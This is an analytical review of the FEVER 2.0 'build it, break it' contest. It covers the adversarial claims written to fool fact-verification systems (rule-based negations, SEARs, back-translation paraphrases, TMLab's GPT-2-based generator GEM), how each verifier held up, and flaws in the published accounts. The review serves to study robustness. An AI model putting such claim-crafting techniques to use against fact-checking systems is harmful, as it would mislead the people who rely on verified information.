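Thorne and Vlachos suggested that the networks relied on word overlap, as other researchers had already found with inference models. A claim that shares most of its words with the evidence looks supported, and adding "not" barely changes the overlap. The networks may instead have answered REFUTED whenever a claim contained "not". Relying on overlap would cause errors when negation made a true claim false, whereas relying on "not" would cause errors when negation made a false claim true, as with *Bullitt*. Thorne and Vlachos did not break their results down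 by label, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Athene's results have a different explanation. The organisers looked at its answers and found that it mostly labelled the altered claims SUPPORTED. It had the right sentences in most cases, so the errors came from how it labelled the claims. Because a negated claim can only be SUPPORTED or REFUTED, a system that keeps answering SUPPORTED is right about half the time if the two labels are equally common. Athene's accuracy was 57.0% on simple negations and 53.0% on complex ones. Its small losses there are therefore poor evidence that it could handle negation.

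Papelo mostly answered NOTENOUGHINFO, which needs no evidence. This helped its score on the balanced test, where a third of the claims had that label. If Papelo got all of those right, its FEVER score of 54.4% means it got only about 32% of the other claims right. On the complex negations, where NOTENOUGHINFO was never the right answer, its FEVER score was 28.8%.

Thorne and Vlachos also built a sample contest entry of 1,000 altered claims, then used it and a sample of unmodified claims to rank the six systems by resilience. Papelo, fourth in the 2018 contest, came first with 63.2%, ahead of UCLMR with 58.3% and UNC with 57.2%. Some of Papelo's lead came from its habit of withholding a verdict, which worked best on meaning-preserving rewrites. These made up about 60% of the claims in the entry.

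### Were the altered claims fair?

The organisers checked 300 claims from the sample entry by hand and accepted 270. In 21 of the 30 rejected claims, a rule had used "it" for a person. Another eight came from original claims whose wording was too complicated for the rules, and one repeated a grammatical mistake in the original.

The entry had a raw potency of 62.6%, and 90% of its claims were acceptable, which gave it a potency of 56.3%. The organisers accepted 97% of the unmodified claims, which had a potency of 44.1%. The rules therefore raised potency by about 12 points over ordinary FEVER claims, with almost no human work.

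The correct label can depend on fine distinctions, however. One rule listed in Thorne's thesis changes "an American" to "a Canadian" in a SUPPORTED claim and labels the new claim REFUTED. By the standard the dataset's guidelines set for "Shakira is Canadian", the correct label would usually be NOTENOUGHINFO.

### Rules against automatic methods

Writing rules by hand takes knowledge of the dataset. In their companion paper, Thorne and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could do as well. They compared two other ways of altering claims with a set of 61 handwritten rules, which had four fewer meaning-preserving rewrites than the earlier set.

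The first was semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) described a program that paraphrases sentences by translating them into another language and back, and looks for paraphrases that change a model's answer. It then turns the changes into general replacement rules and selects a set that causes many errors without much duplication. One rule replaced "movie" with "film", which reversed 2% of the correct predictions of a program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

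Thorne and colleagues made three sets of claims with SEARs. For one set, they reused the rules from the film-review program. For the other two, they learned new rules from the errors of UNC's system, first on a sample of 1,000 development claims and then on all 9,999. The sample took about a day and the full set more than two months, because the method has to query the model so many times.

The second automatic method was a paraphraser that did not consult any verifier. It replaced nouns and adjectives with alternatives from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and then translated the sentence into another language and back to smooth out the grammar. To filter the results, the organisers computed

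*P(x″ | x) / P(x | x)*

where *x* is the original claim, *x″* is the paraphrase and *P* is the probability that the translation model gives to producing one sentence from the other. A low ratio suggests that the meaning has drifted. But very high ratios often belonged to nonsense with many repeated words, so the organisers dropped the top and bottom quarters and kept the middle half.

Each method produced thousands of claims from the 9,999 claims of an early FEVER test set. The organisers drew a balanced sample of 1,000 from each method's claims and ran the six systems on it. To estimate the correctness rate, they checked about 100 claims per method blind, judging each label against the original evidence.

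| Method | Claims produced | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 21,348 | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Unmodified claims | | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs, all development claims | 3,668 | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| SEARs, sample of 1,000 | 4,144 | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| SEARs, film reviews | 7,386 | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| WordNet and back-translation | 14,046 | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

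The paraphraser caused the most failures but ranked last because only about a third of its claims were correct. Both automatic methods ranked below unaltered claims.

SEARs and the paraphraser made mistakes for different reasons. SEARs often replaced "a" with "the", which made claims nonsensical or changed their meaning, and sometimes deleted words such as "only". Ribeiro and colleagues had experts review the rules, and the experts accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 for film reviews but only 8.7 out of 20 for questions about pictures. Thorne and colleagues do not describe such a review for FEVER, and if there was none, that may explain part of the low correctness rate. The paraphraser often chose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. It also replaced some names with pronouns, which is against the guidelines.

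### What the raw potencies can support

The results do not establish that either method made valid claims any harder, because failures on incorrect claims could explain the higher raw potencies. Suppose the systems failed on 44.79% of each method's correct claims, the same rate as on ordinary FEVER claims. To reach the paraphraser's raw potency of 65.64%, they would then have had to fail on about 76% of its incorrect claims. For SEARs with all the development claims, the figure is about 80%. Failure rates this high are believable for garbled or mislabelled sentences.

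The hand-written rules did expose a real weakness in the systems. Even if the systems failed on every incorrect claim that the rules produced, they must also have failed on about 59% of the correct ones, 14 points above the rate for unmodified claims.

The order at the bottom of the table is less certain. With 100 checked claims and a correctness rate near 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points, enough to swap the paraphraser and the film-review version of SEARs, whose potencies differ by less than 1.5 points. The hand-written rules' lead is much too large for this kind of error to explain.

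Thorne and colleagues concluded that the 2018 evaluation had been adequate for assessing how well systems generalise, because the systems with the best FEVER scores that year, except for Papelo, were also the most resilient. The evidence for this is thin. Much of the agreement comes from the gap between the four reference systems, with resilience between 44.0% and 58.7%, and the two baselines, both below 27%. Among those four, UNC was only one point ahead of UCLMR, and Papelo went from last on FEVER score to first on resilience.

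The paper's account of Papelo is also too favourable. It says that the rules affected Papelo only marginally, apparently because its FEVER score on the altered claims (56.36%) was close to its score in the 2018 contest (57.04%). But the contest used different test claims. Papelo scored 73.87% on the original versions of the altered claims, so the rules lowered its score by 17.5 points.

### A later rerun

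For his thesis, Thorne repeated the comparison with 103 rules, samples of 5,000 claims per method, and a RoBERTa-based verifier in place of the two weak baselines. The rules again had the highest potency, but by a smaller margin. The three kinds of rule scored between 39.5% and 40.3%, against 33.8% for unmodified claims. How much the attack had weakened is unclear, because in a direct before-and-after comparison in the same thesis, the rules still lowered the four reference systems' FEVER scores by between 18 and 29 points.

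The rerun also showed that the WordNet step had ruined the paraphraser. Without it, back-translation produced correct claims 79.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% with it, and had a potency of 36.8%, slightly above that of unmodified claims. SEARs did worse than before when Thorne used it against networks trained on FEVER, with correctness rates between 18% and 28%. One of its changes replaced the full stop at the end of a claim with ", not a movie".

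## How well did the builders' systems hold up under attack?

All eight verifiers did much worse on the breakers' claims than on ordinary FEVER claims. Their average score fell from about 58% to about 29%. Papelo ranked seventh on ordinary claims but first on the breakers' claims. The reasons involve how each system looks for evidence and what it answers when it finds none.

### The five systems from 2018

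The organisers' baseline has the simplest design. It searches with TF-IDF, joins the five best sentences into one text, and passes that text and the claim to the Decomposable Attention network, which matches words in the claim with words in the evidence and compares the pairs. In 2018 the baseline found complete evidence for only 47.87% of the claims that needed it.

UNC, UCLMR and Athene instead used versions of ESIM, a network that was popular among the 2018 teams, according to *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* (2019). ESIM also matches words, but it first processes both texts in order. The three systems differ more in how they find evidence.

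UNC's system matched keywords in the claim with page titles and then used a neural network to score the sentences on those pages. It also followed hyperlinks in the sentences it had already found, which can lead from Lily James's page to the *Downton Abbey* page. When ESIM judged the claim, it also received the relevance scores of the chosen sentences.

UCLMR looked for page titles inside the claim. It chose sentences by the words they shared with the claim and by their position in the article. It then reached a separate verdict on the claim from each sentence, merged the verdicts with a small neural network, and dropped the sentences that disagreed with the result.

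Athene sent every noun phrase in the claim to Wikipedia's search engine and threw out pages whose titles contained words that were not in the claim. One network chose five sentences, and another compared each with the claim and pooled the results into a single decision.

Papelo works differently. Malon (2019), in *Team Papelo*, explains that it collects pages by TF-IDF and adds any page whose title matches a name in the claim. It then reads up to 50 sentences from each page, an average of 128 per claim, and judges every sentence separately. The judge is a transformer, a type of neural network, which OpenAI had already trained to predict the next word in books. (Hidey and colleagues later described Papelo as having no pre-training, which contradicts Malon's account.) Three rules turn the separate judgments into a label:

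- If any sentence supports the claim, the label is SUPPORTED.
- If no sentence supports it but at least one refutes it, the label is REFUTED.
- If no sentence does either, the label is NOTENOUGHINFO.

Papelo answers NOTENOUGHINFO by default. It returns only sentences that agree with its label. In 2018, 92.18% of the sentences it returned were correct evidence, but it found complete evidence for only 50.02% of the claims that needed it.

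Malon also decided not to handle claims that need several sentences of evidence. Only 623 of the 9,999 development claims he examined could not be verified from a single sentence, and he thought many of those needed less evidence than the annotators had recorded. When a claim does need several sentences, Papelo should usually answer NOTENOUGHINFO, because no single sentence supports or refutes the claim.

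### The three new systems

Stammbach and Neumann (2019, *Team DOMLIN*) built DOMLIN at the German research centre DFKI. In a preliminary experiment, they gave BERT the annotated evidence for SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, and it labelled 92.8% of the claims correctly. They therefore concentrated on finding evidence.

They reused Athene's page search. Adding the pages found by UCLMR and UNC would have raised the share of relevant pages found from 78.6% to 80.2%, but lowered the share of retrieved pages that were relevant from 28.3% to 6.2%.

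DOMLIN's main innovation was to select sentences in two stages, each with its own BERT network. Stammbach and Neumann give the example of the claim "Ryan Gosling has been to a country in Africa". A sentence on Gosling's page mentions that he has travelled to Chad, and a sentence on Chad's page places it in Central Africa. Without the Gosling sentence, even a person couldn't tell that the Chad sentence is relevant.

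The first BERT network scores every sentence on the retrieved pages against the claim. When a sentence scores above zero, the system follows the links on its page, and a second network scores the sentences on the linked pages. The second network's input includes both the claim and the sentence that led there, so it can score the Chad sentence as useful. If the final label were always right, the second stage would have raised the FEVER score on development claims from 91.6% to 93.2%, twice the gain UNC reported from following links.

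Labelling the claims was harder than the preliminary experiment had suggested. When a third BERT network read the five best sentences for every claim, it labelled only 56.0% of the development claims correctly. It was right on 80.20% of the NOTENOUGHINFO claims but less than half of the others. Stammbach and Neumann thought it had learned to rely on the length of the evidence. In training, most SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims had one annotated sentence, while NOTENOUGHINFO claims had five retrieved ones. At test time every claim had five, so most of them resembled the NOTENOUGHINFO claims from training.

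In the submitted version, the network read only sentences that scored above zero, and the system answered NOTENOUGHINFO automatically if there were none. Accuracy was 75.7% on the roughly 17,000 development claims with such a sentence and 72.1% on all 19,998, so about half of the automatic answers were right. The network now had the opposite bias, recognising 92.90% of the SUPPORTED claims but only 51.77% of the NOTENOUGHINFO claims. Stammbach and Neumann tried adding unanswerable questions from a reading-comprehension dataset to the training examples, but overall accuracy fell to 71.1%.

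According to the overview by Thorne and colleagues, CUNLP found pages by combining Google and TF-IDF searches. It then selected sentences with a pointer network, which picked them one at a time from a list of candidates that BERT had turned into numbers. The network took its earlier picks into account, so it could in principle choose the sentence about Chad because it had already chosen the one about Gosling.

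Developers usually train a pointer network by comparing each sentence it picks with the annotated evidence. CUNLP instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The pointer network picked sentences, a smaller network predicted the label from them, and the reward was the FEVER score, the same measure the contest used.

The gain from reinforcement learning was small. Hidey and colleagues also trained a version without it, and both versions had a label accuracy of 74.6% on ordinary development claims. Reinforcement learning raised evidence recall from 86.1% to 87.5% and the FEVER score from 68.6% to 69.2%.

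GPLSI, a team from the universities of Alicante and Havana, kept Athene's page search and ESIM network and changed only how the system chose sentences. It took the 15 sentences that Athene's method ranked highest and reduced them and the claim to triples of subject, action and object. For example, "Peter Yates directed Bullitt" would become (Peter Yates, directed, Bullitt). It then measured how similar in meaning each part of the claim was to the matching part of the sentence, ranked the sentences by their least similar part, and used the top five as evidence.

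This ranking has a weakness when a claim is false. The sentence that refutes "Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt" has the same action and object but a different subject, so its rank depends on the subject. The team noticed a similar problem with negation. At first, the system treated two triples as dissimilar if only one contained a word such as "not", which pushed out sentences that refuted the claim. The team later removed this rule.

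### The scores

Thorne and colleagues published the FEVER scores and resilience scores below. The other two columns and the averages are calculated from them.

| System | FEVER score on the ordinary test (%) | Resilience (%) | Drop (points) | Share of score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN | 68.46 | 35.82 | 32.6 | 52 |
| CUNLP | 67.08 | 32.92 | 34.2 | 49 |
| UNC | 64.21 | 30.47 | 33.7 | 47 |
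| UCLMR | 62.52 | 35.83 | 26.7 | 57 |
| Athene | 61.58 | 25.35 | 36.2 | 41 |
| GPLSI | 58.07 | 19.63 | 38.4 | 34 |
| Papelo | 57.36 | 37.31 | 20.1 | 65 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 | 16.4 | 40 |
| Average | 58.34 | 28.55 | 29.8 | 49 |

The baseline lost the fewest points, but only because its score was low to begin with. Papelo kept the largest share of its score under attack, and GPLSI kept the smallest.

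The breakers' sets almost certainly still included the rejected claims, which would account for some of the drop. Even if every system failed on all of those claims, the systems' average on the sound claims would be about 36%, 22 points below their average on ordinary claims.

Hidey and colleagues published more detailed results for CUNLP's original system on the half of the breakers' claims that the organisers had released. Its label accuracy was 44.04%, compared with 74.6% on ordinary development claims, and its evidence recall was 57.56%, compared with 87.5%. In the organisers' trial attacks, by contrast, most systems had kept most of their evidence recall.

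The newer systems' gains on ordinary claims mostly carried over to adversarial claims. DOMLIN scored 4.3 points higher than UNC, the 2018 winner, on the ordinary test and 5.4 points higher in resilience. CUNLP led UNC by 2.9 and 2.5 points respectively. GPLSI was the exception among the new entries. Its design was almost the same as Athene's, but it scored 3.5 points lower on ordinary claims and 5.7 points lower in resilience. The likely cause is its new method of choosing sentences, even though on ordinary development claims that method found at least one annotated sentence almost as often as Athene's did (12,547 claims versus 12,594).

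### The change of order

DOMLIN and CUNLP, the two best systems on ordinary claims, came third and fourth in resilience. Papelo rose from seventh to first, and UCLMR from fourth to second. The other systems kept the same relative order in both rankings: DOMLIN, CUNLP, UNC, Athene, GPLSI and the baseline.

Papelo's resilience score was 1.5 percentage points ahead of UCLMR's, which was 0.01 points ahead of DOMLIN's. If the claims are treated as a random sample of what the breakers could have written, the standard error of a typical resilience score is about 1.7 points, mostly because the sets from TMLab and NbAuzDrLqg were so small. Every system was tested on the same claims, so comparisons are somewhat more reliable than this error suggests, but the order of the top three is still uncertain. Papelo's rise from seventh place is harder to attribute to chance, because it started 4 points behind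 Athene and finished 12 points ahead.

UCLMR may have had an unintended advantage. Thorne and Vlachos ran their trial attacks on a version of it that had trained on some of the development claims. CUNLP made most of its attacks by altering development claims, and the organisers' rules also rewrote existing claims. If the contest used the same version of UCLMR, the system had trained on the originals of some of the claims in sets that made up about half of the resilience score. This might not always have helped, since an altered claim can have a different label from the original, but it would make UCLMR's second place less impressive.

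The contest also scored CUNLP's system on CUNLP's own claims, which carried about a quarter of the weight. This probably did not help the system much, because Hidey and colleagues wrote that they had designed the claims to be hard for their own model too.

### Does it pay to answer NOTENOUGHINFO?

Papelo had mostly predicted NOTENOUGHINFO in the organisers' trial attacks. The same tendency may explain why it ranked first, since that label earns credit without evidence.

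A program that always answers NOT ENOUGH INFO would score 33.3% on any balanced set of claims, so its resilience would be the same. Only three of the eight systems had higher resilience. Papelo beat the program by 4.0 points, and UCLMR and DOMLIN each beat it by 2.5. CUNLP fell 0.4 points short. On ordinary claims, seven of the eight systems beat the program by at least 24 points.

The organisers did not publish such a floor for the attack round. It is inferred from their scoring rules and depends on the scored sets being balanced. Breakers had to submit balanced sets, and the label counts that Hidey and colleagues give for CUNLP's claims add up to 333 for each label. But the organisers scored only the half of each set that they kept hidden, and they did not report its label counts. If they split the sets at random, the floor would typically move by a little over one point in either direction.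 CUNLP could therefore have been above it, and the margins for UCLMR and DOMLIN are not much larger than this uncertainty.

CUNLP's claims also show that NOTENOUGHINFO was the easiest label to get credit for. Hidey and colleagues list the potency of each kind of claim separately for each label. Averaging these figures, weighted by the number of claims, gives the systems' average FEVER score for each label:

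| Correct label | CUNLP's claims | Average FEVER score of the systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | 333 | 25 |
| REFUTED | 333 | 22 |
| NOTENOUGHINFO | 333 | 49 |

The systems earned about half of their credit on these claims from the third that needed no evidence. However, the figures don't show whether the systems recognised that information was missing or just answered NOTENOUGHINFO when they found nothing useful, because the score treats both the same.

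Papelo's resilience score allows a rough estimate of its accuracy on each type of claim, again assuming balanced sets. If it got every NOTENOUGHINFO claim right, it must have verified only about 6% of the SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims. If it got 80% of the NOTENOUGHINFO claims right, it verified about 16% of the others. In either case, Papelo could have come first in resilience while failing on most of the claims that required it to find evidence.

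Not every system relied on NOTENOUGHINFO, though. All the claims that Papelo wrote as a breaker had the correct label NOTENOUGHINFO, and the eight systems labelled about 71% of them as supported or refuted.

DOMLIN is a better test of the explanation because it was nearly as resilient as UCLMR and only 1.5 points behind Papelo. It automatically answered NOTENOUGHINFO when no sentence scored above zero, but on ordinary development claims it still tended to give a verdict too often and recognised only about six in ten of the NOTENOUGHINFO claims. A general preference for that label therefore does not easily explain its resilience. However, unfamiliar wording could have triggered the automatic answer more often under attack. The organisers did not break down each system's scores by label, so how much of DOMLIN's resilience came from this default is unknown.

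## How did the winning breaker team write its claims?

TMLab, the Samsung team that won the break round, had a language model write about two thirds of its claims and people write the rest. The organisers had made their trial attacks by altering existing FEVER claims, which already had evidence. TMLab started from Wikipedia pages instead, so someone had to label every new claim and find the evidence for it.

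The team called its model GEM (Generative Enhanced Model). It is a modified version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. Niewiński and colleagues suggested that many verifiers might cope badly with text from a neural language model because they relied on such models themselves. They did not test this separately.

### Adding target words to GPT-2

GPT-2 continues a text one token at a time. It calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, adds either the most probable token or one drawn at random, and repeats this with the longer text. The user chooses the opening text but has very little control over what follows.

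GEM takes a context passage to continue, as GPT-2 does, and a list of target words that the next sentence should use. In one of the team's examples, the context is about Lasse Hoile, a Danish artist who has designed live visuals for the American progressive metal band Dream Theater. The target words were "true", "fact", "Swedish", "progressive", "metal", "band" and "Stockholm", and GEM wrote "Hoile's true interest is in fact the Swedish progressive metal band, Stockholm." The sentence is fluent, but nothing in the context supports it.

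The team added a second encoder, a part of the network that turns text into lists of numbers, to handle the target words. GPT-2 processes the context and the tokens it has already written with the same weights (the numbers that a network adjusts during training) and joins the results into one sequence. It has no marker for where the context ends and doesn't need one, because all of it is text to continue. GEM has to keep the target words separate, because they are only words to use somewhere in the next sentence.

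The team therefore gave the target encoder its own weights, starting from random values, and had GEM add a learned marker to every context token. The rest of the model started from GPT-2's weights, to keep what GPT-2 had learned about English. These additions made GEM 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the version of GPT-2 it came from.

### Training on Wikipedia

The team trained GEM on the copy of Wikipedia that came with FEVER, about 30 million sentences. It made each training example from one article:

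1. Pick a sentence at random.
2. Take between 20% and 60% of its words as target words.
3. Add a few random words that are not in the sentence, up to 10%.
4. Use the sentences before it as the context.
5. Train GEM to predict the chosen sentence and the ones after it.

The team added the random words to stop GEM from simply copying its target list into the output. When the team later used GEM to write claims, the target words came from a different page and some would not fit, so the model had to learn to leave words out.

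The team measured progress by the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly.

| Model | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 as published | 37% |
| GPT-2 after further training on FEVER's Wikipedia text | 43% |
| GEM at the start of training | 3% |
| GEM after one pass through the data | 47% |
| GEM after six passes | 53% |

GEM's 53% is better than it looks, because the target words help with only one sentence. Niewiński and colleagues estimated that GEM predicted about five sentences per example. If it got the first one entirely right and did as well on the other four as the retrained GPT-2, its accuracy would be

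(100% + 4 × 43%) / 5 = 54.4%

They worked backwards from 53% to estimate that GEM predicted up to 93% of the tokens in the first sentence. That is probably too high, since at most 60% of the sentence's words were on the target list and GEM had to guess the rest. The estimate also depends heavily on the figure for the other four sentences. If GEM predicted 45% of those tokens instead of 43%, the estimate for the first sentence would fall to 85%.

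None of this training involved a verifier. GEM learned to write sentences like Wikipedia's, so anything that made its claims hard for the verifiers had to come from what the team gave it to write about.

### From two linked pages to a claim

The team wanted claims that no single sentence could settle, so it based each claim on two Wikipedia pages. It picked the first page at random and the second from the pages linked in the first page's opening five sentences. It excluded a linked page if its title shared a word with the first page's title, or if the link text matched the linked page's title. Niewiński and colleagues did not explain these exclusions, which make the second page harder to find by matching names. For example, a link that reads "RDP" can lead to a page titled *Remote Desktop Protocol*.

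The context mixed sentences from both pages. The target words came from the second page's second sentence, which the team left out of the context. The team then put the first page's title at the end of the context so that GEM's sentence would start as a statement about that page's subject.

A program then removed claims shorter than 30 or longer than 200 characters, claims that did not end in a full stop, and claims with a word that appeared nowhere in Wikipedia. It also removed claims with a number or date that was not on the first page, and claims too similar to that page's opening sentence, since claims that similar would have been easy to verify.

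One example is GEM's claim about Remmina, a program for operating one computer from another. Remmina's page describes it as software for POSIX-based operating systems, a family that includes Linux, and adds that it is also available on FreeBSD, another operating system. The second page was *Remote Desktop Protocol* (RDP), about Microsoft's method for such connections. The target words were "RDP", "client", "for", "must", "run" and "software". GEM's claim begins "Remmina is a standalone RDP client for Windows" and then says that it has to run on Linux, as a user, or the software will not be available.

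A person who knows computers would notice that the two halves of the claim don't fit together, but this is harder for a verifier. It should find Remmina's page easily, since the claim starts with the name. However, "RDP", "client" and "software" all appear in the source pages, so a network that relies on shared words will tend to treat the claim as supported. The sentence that contradicts the claim mentions POSIX and not Windows, so the verifier also needs to have learned that Windows is not in the POSIX family.

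Some of GEM's claims could probably be classified correctly without combining information from several Wikipedia pages, although Thorne and colleagues wrote in their overview that this was required. A claim with two parts is false if either part is false, so one sentence can be enough to refute it even when the claim's words come from two pages. The sentence about POSIX is nearly enough to refute the Remmina claim.

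Another published example is hard because its correct label is unclear. The first page was about Joseph Cao, a Republican who represented a Louisiana district in Congress, and the second was about the Republican Party. GEM generated the claim that Cao was elected in 2009 and had named prominent Republicans as "the dominant value players during his time in the House". His page gives his time in office as 2009 to 2011, and members of the House normally win their seats the year before they take them, so the claim is probably REFUTED. But Wikipedia is unlikely to record whom he named as dominant value players, which points to NOTENOUGHINFO. A reader might also reject the claim because that phrase is meaningless. Niewiński and colleagues did not publish its label.

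### What the linguists made of it

Two linguists labelled the generated claims independently and agreed on 58.5% of them. The labels were very unbalanced:

| Label | Share of generated claims |
|---|---|
| REFUTED | 72.6% |
| NOTENOUGHINFO | 13.7% |
| SUPPORTED | 4.3% |
| Language errors | 9.4% |

Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 56% of the claims. If both linguists used the labels in roughly these proportions, their 58.5% agreement gives a Fleiss's kappa of only about 0.06, compared with 0.68 for the original FEVER annotators. The true kappa could be higher, because the table may show the labels after the linguists had settled their disagreements, and one of them may at first have used NOTENOUGHINFO much more often than the other. Niewiński and colleagues did not explain how the disagreements were settled. Still, the low agreement suggests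 that many claims resembled the one about Joseph Cao.

GEM produced few true claims because it put words from one page into a sentence about another, and such combinations are rarely true by chance. Niewiński and colleagues thought that GPT-2 already tended to make factual errors and that their procedure might have strengthened this tendency.

The team had no direct way to correct it, because GEM's second input controlled a claim's words and not its truth. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) describes the method as giving GPT-2 the claim's intended label. That doesn't match the team's own account, and a model given the label should have produced more than 4.3% SUPPORTED claims.

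### The claims that people wrote

The rules required equal numbers of each label, so the team needed many more SUPPORTED claims and wrote them by hand. Finding 52 of them (a third of its final entry) in GEM's output would have meant labelling about 1,200 claims. The team used several tricks, and Niewiński and colleagues published an example of each of five:

- **Negation:** "K2 is not the highest mountain in the world." The claim is true, so a verifier that takes "not" as a sign of a false claim would get it wrong. Evidence that K2 is the second-highest mountain would settle it, provided the verifier can infer that the second-highest is not the highest.
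- **Comparison:** "Łączka does not lay as close to Siedlce as Żuków." A verifier has to find how far each of two Polish places is from the town of Siedlce and compare the distances.
- **Polysemy** (words with several meanings): "There is a fashion house with a word meaning 'sweet' in its name." This is probably Dolce & Gabbana, as *dolce* is Italian for "sweet". The claim contains no name to search for.
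- **Double negation:** a sentence about the double negation theorem in logic that itself begins "It is not true that one can falsely say".
- **Paraphrase:** a sentence about physicists' search for a theory of everything, which describes it as "a final theory". For claims of this type, the team borrowed phrases from Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with the claim or its evidence.

Some of these claims are fairer than others. A fact-checker might well come across the one about K2. Many people would get the double negation wrong on a first reading, and the comparison has a grammatical mistake ("lay" for "lie"). However, even a very contrived claim could count as correct.

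### Results by type of claim

TMLab submitted 155 claims, 104 generated by GEM and 51 written by people. Since 51 is almost exactly a third of 155, the hand-written claims probably made up nearly all of the SUPPORTED third, and GEM probably generated the REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO claims.

Judging by the correctness rate, the organisers accepted 67 of TMLab's 79 claims in the hidden test and rejected 12. Niewiński and colleagues attribute most of the rejections to grammatical errors, such as repeated words and wrong verb forms.

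Thorne and colleagues also broke down the eight systems' results by type of attack. They used only accepted claims and left out types with five or fewer, so two of TMLab's types appear below. The last two rows are calculated.

| Type of claim | Claims in the hidden test | Average label accuracy (%) | Average FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by GEM | 44 | 40.63 | 38.07 |
| Paraphrase | 9 | 43.06 | 0.00 |
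| Other accepted claims | 14 | not published | 0 |
| Rejected claims | 12 | not published | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are inferred from TMLab's raw potency, which means that the eight systems earned credit for 134 of their 632 verdicts on its claims. Their FEVER score of 38.07% on the 44 accepted generated claims also equals 134 verdicts, out of 352. The systems therefore seem to have earned no credit on the other 35 claims. This assumes that the organisers calculated both percentages from the same answers. The zeros are uncertain, because it would be a little surprising if all eight systems failed on every rejected claim.

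The score of zero on the paraphrase claims doesn't depend on this calculation. The systems chose the right label 43% of the time, but never together with the evidence that TMLab had recorded. There were only nine of these claims, so the result shows that this type was hard, but not reliably how hard.

Later accounts have confused the paraphrase claims with GEM's. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, named GEM's method "Fact Mixing" and credited it with the paraphrase claims' FEVER score of zero. The organisers reported 38.07% for GEM's claims. The mistake is understandable, because the organisers' overview describes the paraphrase attack as automated, while Niewiński and colleagues list paraphrase among the tricks they used when writing claims by hand. The team's account of its own work is more reliable.

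### How much of the win came from the model?

The systems had a lower average score on four of CUNLP's six types of attack than on GEM's claims. This does not support Niewiński and colleagues' conclusion that GEM's claims appeared to be the most challenging in the contest.

GEM's claims alone would have been about as effective as those of the runner-up, CUNLP, if the organisers divided TMLab's claims in the same proportions as the whole entry. In that case, the hidden test had 53 generated claims, of which the organisers accepted 44, or 83%. The systems failed on 62% of the accepted claims. If they also failed on all nine rejected ones, GEM's raw potency was 68%. Multiplying by the correctness rate gives a potency of 51% to 57%, depending on whether raw potency includes the rejected claims, compared with 55.79% for CUNLP. By this estimate, the hand-written third of the entry gave TMLab its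 clear lead.

This comparison is unfair to GEM in one respect, because GEM probably supplied all of TMLab's NOTENOUGHINFO claims, which need no evidence. If those were half of GEM's 44 accepted claims, a program that always answered NOTENOUGHINFO would have scored 50% on GEM's claims and zero on hand-written SUPPORTED ones. The 134 credited verdicts could all have come from NOTENOUGHINFO claims, in which case the systems failed on GEM's REFUTED claims as completely as on the hand-written claims. The organisers did not publish TMLab's scores by label, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of the author from that of the label.

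People also labelled the generated claims, found the evidence sentences and discarded output with language errors. In their companion paper, Thorne and colleagues had described a trade-off between how automated an attack is and how many of its claims are correct. With this human work, TMLab's correctness rate was far above those of the organisers' two automatic methods and close to that of the organisers' hand-written rules. But the rules could produce thousands of claims, and TMLab's entry used less than a sixth of the number it was allowed.

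Hidey and colleagues, whose team came second, accepted that GPT-2 was effective but argued that their own approach was easier to control and closer to the problems of real fact-checking. The point about control is fair, since the winning team could not choose the labels of GEM's claims and could choose their topics only through the words it supplied. The point about real fact-checking also seems fair, since a politician or journalist is unlikely to make the claim about dominant value players.

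Atanasova and colleagues tried to automate more of the work the following year. They also used GPT-2, but gave it an evidence sentence to write about, so that no one had to search for evidence afterwards. They trained a separate model for each label and used an inference program to discard claims that seemed to have the wrong one. When they checked 312 of the claims by hand, the intended labels had a macro F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight) of only 58.9 out of 100. The claims were mostly fluent, but a person still had to read each one to check its label.

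## What did the other breakers try, and which attacks worked?

CUNLP, the Columbia University team that finished second, submitted about 1,000 claims, more than six times as many as TMLab. It could write so many because it based most of them on claims in FEVER's development set, which already had labels and evidence. Kim and Allan, who competed as NbAuzDrLqg, built 203 claims directly from Wikipedia. Papelo submitted only NOTENOUGHINFO claims.

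Hidey and colleagues wanted CUNLP's claims to resemble the ones people make in news articles, speeches and debates. Professional fact-checkers often have to combine several sources to check such claims, while a single sentence settles most FEVER claims. The system that members of the group built in 2018 had found 86% of the evidence when a claim needed one sentence, but only 17% when it needed two and 3% when it needed more. The team also ran UNC, UCLMR and Athene on FEVER claims and examined the ones on which the three systems disagreed. These claims often contained percentages, amounts of money, quantities or dates.

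The team counted 417 claims with several statements, 313 about time, and 270 with changed words or ambiguous names. Its more detailed counts add up to 466, 313 and 220, probably because it described 50 claims as part of the first group but counted them in the last.

### Claims that make several statements

A program joined pairs of FEVER claims about the same subject with "and", and gave each new claim a label by a simple rule:

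- SUPPORTED if both halves are SUPPORTED
- REFUTED if at least one half is REFUTED
- NOTENOUGHINFO in all other cases

The claim "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author" is labeled NOTENOUGHINFO because Wikipedia's page on the actress says she was an author but doesn't mention New York.

One page is enough to check each joined claim, so finding the evidence was not the hard part. In the half of the claims that the organisers released, CUNLP's own system found the recorded evidence for 92% of the joined claims that had any, but it labelled only 17% of the joined claims correctly. It may have answered SUPPORTED whenever it found evidence for one part of a claim. That answer was always wrong, because CUNLP submitted no joined claims with that label.

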